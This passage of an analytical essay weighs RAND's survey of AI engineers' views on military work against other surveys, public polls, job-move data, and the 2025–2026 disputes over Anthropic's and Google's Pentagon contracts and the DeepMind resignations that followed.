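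RAND read too much into these principles when it argued that they prove the Pentagon is itself uncomfortable with some uses of AI. The principles concern how the department builds and operates AI, and they don't rule out any particular use. They don't require a person to approve each use of lethal force, only "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. An engineer who objects to unsupervised killing could agree with all five and still not know whether the department intends to do it.

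## Do other surveys and later events support the findings?

### Surveys of AI specialists, 2019–2020

Two teams surveyed AI specialists about military work shortly before RAND did, and both got broadly similar answers. Aiken, Kagan and Page conducted one of the surveys for Georgetown University's CSET and reported it in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020). They emailed about 4,000 people at American AI companies, chosen at random from LinkedIn profiles in six metropolitan areas, and received 160 replies between March and May 2020, a response rate of 4%. (CSET's later comparison with RAND's survey gives 164 replies, a rate of 1.4% and a date of 2019, but the original figures are more credible because 160 is 4% of 4,000.) Ryseff commented on the questionnaire, so this survey and RAND's weren't wholly independent.

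Thirty-eight percent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. This question measured willingness, while RAND's scenarios measured comfort.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read about one Pentagon contract that their employer was supposedly considering bidding for. Among those who read about using machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project. Among those who read about using it in augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective, 42% were willing. Some respondents read about back-office software instead, and others read versions of the first two projects that involved US allies, which made no significant difference to their willingness.

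Only 19 people read about the American headsets, so the 42% represents eight people and has a margin of error of about 22 points. The gap between 86% and 42% is still too wide to be explained by chance, although weather forecasts and headsets differ in more than their purpose. Headsets also don't kill anyone, and presumably fewer people would have agreed to build something that does.

When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to take Pentagon work, about 65% of respondents wrote about doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research or funding. The most common reason against it, given by 59%, was fear of causing harm, followed by restrictions on research, such as limits on publishing. Respondents choosing from a list of downsides most often picked discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, and much less often picked disagreement with its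 mission. That fits RAND's finding that most engineers accept defensive wars but worry about particular weapons.

Two other results are less encouraging for RAND's proposals. Among people who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative. Talking about China and Russia may therefore mostly persuade people who already feel positive. Also, 67% of respondents knew nothing about the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, understandably, since the principles had been adopted only a few months earlier. After a chance to read them, more than half said that the principles made no difference to their willingness.

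In pilot rounds, the researchers removed references to national security from some survey invitations and saw no discernible change in the response rate. This is weak evidence that mentioning the military doesn't put people off replying, because each round went to 300 people and brought in at most about 18 replies, too few to show anything but a very large effect.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey with a higher response rate: 524 people replied, or 17% of those invited. The survey, run in September and October 2019, covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. It asked whether researchers should work on three military uses of AI. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed surveillance tools for intelligence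 agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed military logistics.

Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on autonomous weapons. The researchers put this question only to those who opposed such work, and 42% of them gave that answer, which implies that roughly three-quarters of all respondents were at least somewhat opposed. RAND found that a very similar share, 71%, were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force.

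The Maven result is harder to reconcile with RAND's. Fifty-nine percent of Zhang and colleagues' respondents supported Google's decision to leave the project and 9% opposed it, whereas RAND's figures suggest that most of the Silicon Valley group could have tolerated the project. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in many countries, and academics were more likely than others to reply. Some respondents may also have been able to tolerate the contract but still been glad that Google listened to its staff.

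Respondents to both surveys answered before ChatGPT's release and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and nobody seems to have put the same questions to a broad sample of technology workers in 2025 or 2026. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) says there is little research "beyond the anecdotal case study" on whether ethical concerns keep commercial AI firms away from the Pentagon. The nearest recent equivalent, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, covers only students. It also measures what they think most job-seeking graduates believe about military work, which is useful because people who object may wrongly suppose that they are alone.

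### Public opinion in 2026

Surveys of the general public are more recent. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, respondents rated the non-lethal uses, such as analysing satellite images, above the lethal ones, and gave the lowest rating to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

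Even so, that system's average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported the system less, but they supported the six uses taken together about as much as anyone else. The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society.

Americans sounded stricter in ITIF's poll of 1,976 adults on February 25, 2026. A large majority wanted a human to decide on lethal force, 49% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% supported deployment. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" on a battlefield, which sounds more like shooting down a missile than attacking people.

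The engineers in RAND's survey widely accepted support work and most strongly resisted unsupervised killing. Neither of the other surveys measures engineers' views, but they make it unlikely that this pattern is unique to people who write software.

### Job moves between technology and defense

Engineers' actions may be better evidence of their views than their survey answers. In *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan (2023) used LinkedIn data to trace technical workers' job moves in the United States from 1998 to 2021. Of the workers who left "Big Tech" (Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix, Google and Microsoft) for another sector, 0.2% went to the Defense Department and 1.7% to defense contractors. More than half went to other software companies.

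People moved more often from contractors to Big Tech (about 7,800 moves) than from Big Tech to contractors (1,800). They also moved more often from the Pentagon to Big Tech (about 1,500) than from Big Tech to the Pentagon (167).

In the same tables, manufacturers also received 1.7% of the people leaving Big Tech, though few engineers have ethical objections to manufacturing. Relative to the number of technical jobs in each sector, manufacturers received about half as many of these people as expected, defense contractors about a third and the Pentagon about a tenth. Most of the contractors' shortfall could therefore come from things that also make manufacturers unattractive to Big Tech workers, such as pay or location, rather than moral objections. For the Pentagon's much larger shortfall, Gehlhaus and colleagues point to the long wait for security clearances, which Ryseff had already blamed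 in 2020.

The data also omit much military work. An Amazon engineer who moves to a team building classified cloud systems hasn't changed sector, and people with secret jobs may not describe them on LinkedIn.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

When Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Fortune (2026) describes the change as part of a decline in employees' influence since Project Maven.

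In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let anyone use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). By early March the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" and told defense contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

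The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. A serious argument for this is that elected officials and courts, not suppliers, should decide what an army may do. The counter-argument is that there is little law on military AI, so a contract may contain the only specific limits. In ITIF's poll, 53% of Americans said that AI firms should be allowed to restrict such military uses, and 29% said that firms should have to give the military full access. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute, though.

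The Daily Perspective's *Tech Workers Draw a Line* (2026) reported on March 1 that more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes two coalitions, including workers at Amazon and Microsoft, that urged their own employers to refuse as Anthropic had.

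On April 27 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to reject the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements. Besides Google, they were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection.

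Google's contract allows "any lawful" government purpose. It also includes a sentence against using the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report. Critics considered the sentence nearly worthless because the contract apparently gives Google no power to enforce it.

Google DeepMind's British employees reacted in early May by beginning a bid to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier AI lab, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A Google director then quit in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass", Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner resigned in July, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind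 Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

Turner had tried to change the deal before leaving. He says in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written under the name turntrout, that he drafted 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to two senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Hassabis and DeepMind had both pledged in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

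*Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an October 21 BBC report that several people had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to. One was Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who said that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. Another was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday.

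Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Biddle writes that the contract gives Israel's military and leading arms makers advanced AI tools. Responding to an earlier letter from DeepMind staff, Google told TIME that the contract covers commercial cloud services for government ministries and is not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

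A Google spokesperson replied to the BBC in more general terms, saying that the company reviews all its public-sector contracts under the same process, applies its AI principles to them, gives employees safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Liguori disputed the claim about retaliation and told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak. Her contract also restricted her from criticising Google after she left. In November, Breese credited her in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) with helping to force a policy reversal on gagging former staff.

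### A small minority, or particular objections?

These events are consistent with the surveys, because some employees can protest even when most of the workforce is willing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018, so the 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter made up just under 5%. If a third of the staff disliked lethal uses of AI, as in RAND's Silicon Valley group, about 28,000 people did, and only one in seven of them signed. The number of signatures would also be consistent with a much smaller share of staff disliking such uses.

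One explanation for the petition's success is that losing even a few valued engineers can hurt an employer, which may struggle to replace them and may find that their resignations put off recruits. This fits reports that Pichai worried most about his top engineers in 2018. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% spoke of resigning, and losing even a tenth of them would hurt any laboratory, which suggests that the threat was believable. But people resign less readily than they say they will. Aiken and colleagues found that resignation and public protest were among the responses that the fewest people considered, and that quietly avoiding the project was the most common response to battlefield work.

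The events of 2026 count against this explanation as a general rule. Turner and Kirsch were researchers at the laboratory that builds Google's most important models, and Google signed even though losing people like them should have hurt the company.

The other explanation, that engineers object to particular uses and distrust particular leaders, has held up better. Anthropic was willing to sell to the military but refused two uses. Turner fought a contract without restrictions on "killer robots or mass surveillance" and proposed terms under which Google could still have made a deal. Kirsch complained about oversight. Secrecy makes trust matter more, because employees can't check what happens on a classified network and have to rely on the people in charge.

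This pattern doesn't fit everyone. The signers of the Maven letter rejected the whole "business of war", and Liguori objected to much more than two forbidden uses. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world would be "a net evil", which no contract clause could fix. People like her are probably a small part of the workforce, but they may be a large part of those who resign, and journalists tend to interview people who resign.

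### Why protest failed in 2026

The 2026 petition at Google drew 600 signatures, or roughly one in 300 of Alphabet's approximately 190,000 employees, compared with one in 21 in 2018. The drop doesn't prove that opposition has faded, because people who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened workers' bargaining power, and that companies hope AI may replace some engineers.

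Refusing had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up one small contract and kept its other government business. By 2026 the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic out of the defense industry for insisting on two limits. Seven other companies were signing, so Google's refusal would have had little effect on the Pentagon. The companies had also invested more in the relationship. Nine AI defense contractors and their employees raised their donations to members of Congress with power over the Pentagon by about 60% between 2022 and 2024, according to an analysis by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

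Perhaps the most important change was that Google had already built Gemini when the Pentagon asked for it. For Maven, Google's engineers had to build algorithms for drone video, and they could refuse. Anyone who improves Gemini improves it for all its customers, including the Pentagon, so an engineer can no longer avoid military work by choosing another team, and a group of engineers can't stop a military project by declining to join it.

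2018 may also have been an unusual year. Microsoft kept bidding for JEDI despite protests from its employees and, as Aiken and colleagues note, won the contract in October 2019. Its president, Brad Smith, had argued that the company should support the people who defend the country, and that taking part would let it join the debate about using new technology responsibly.
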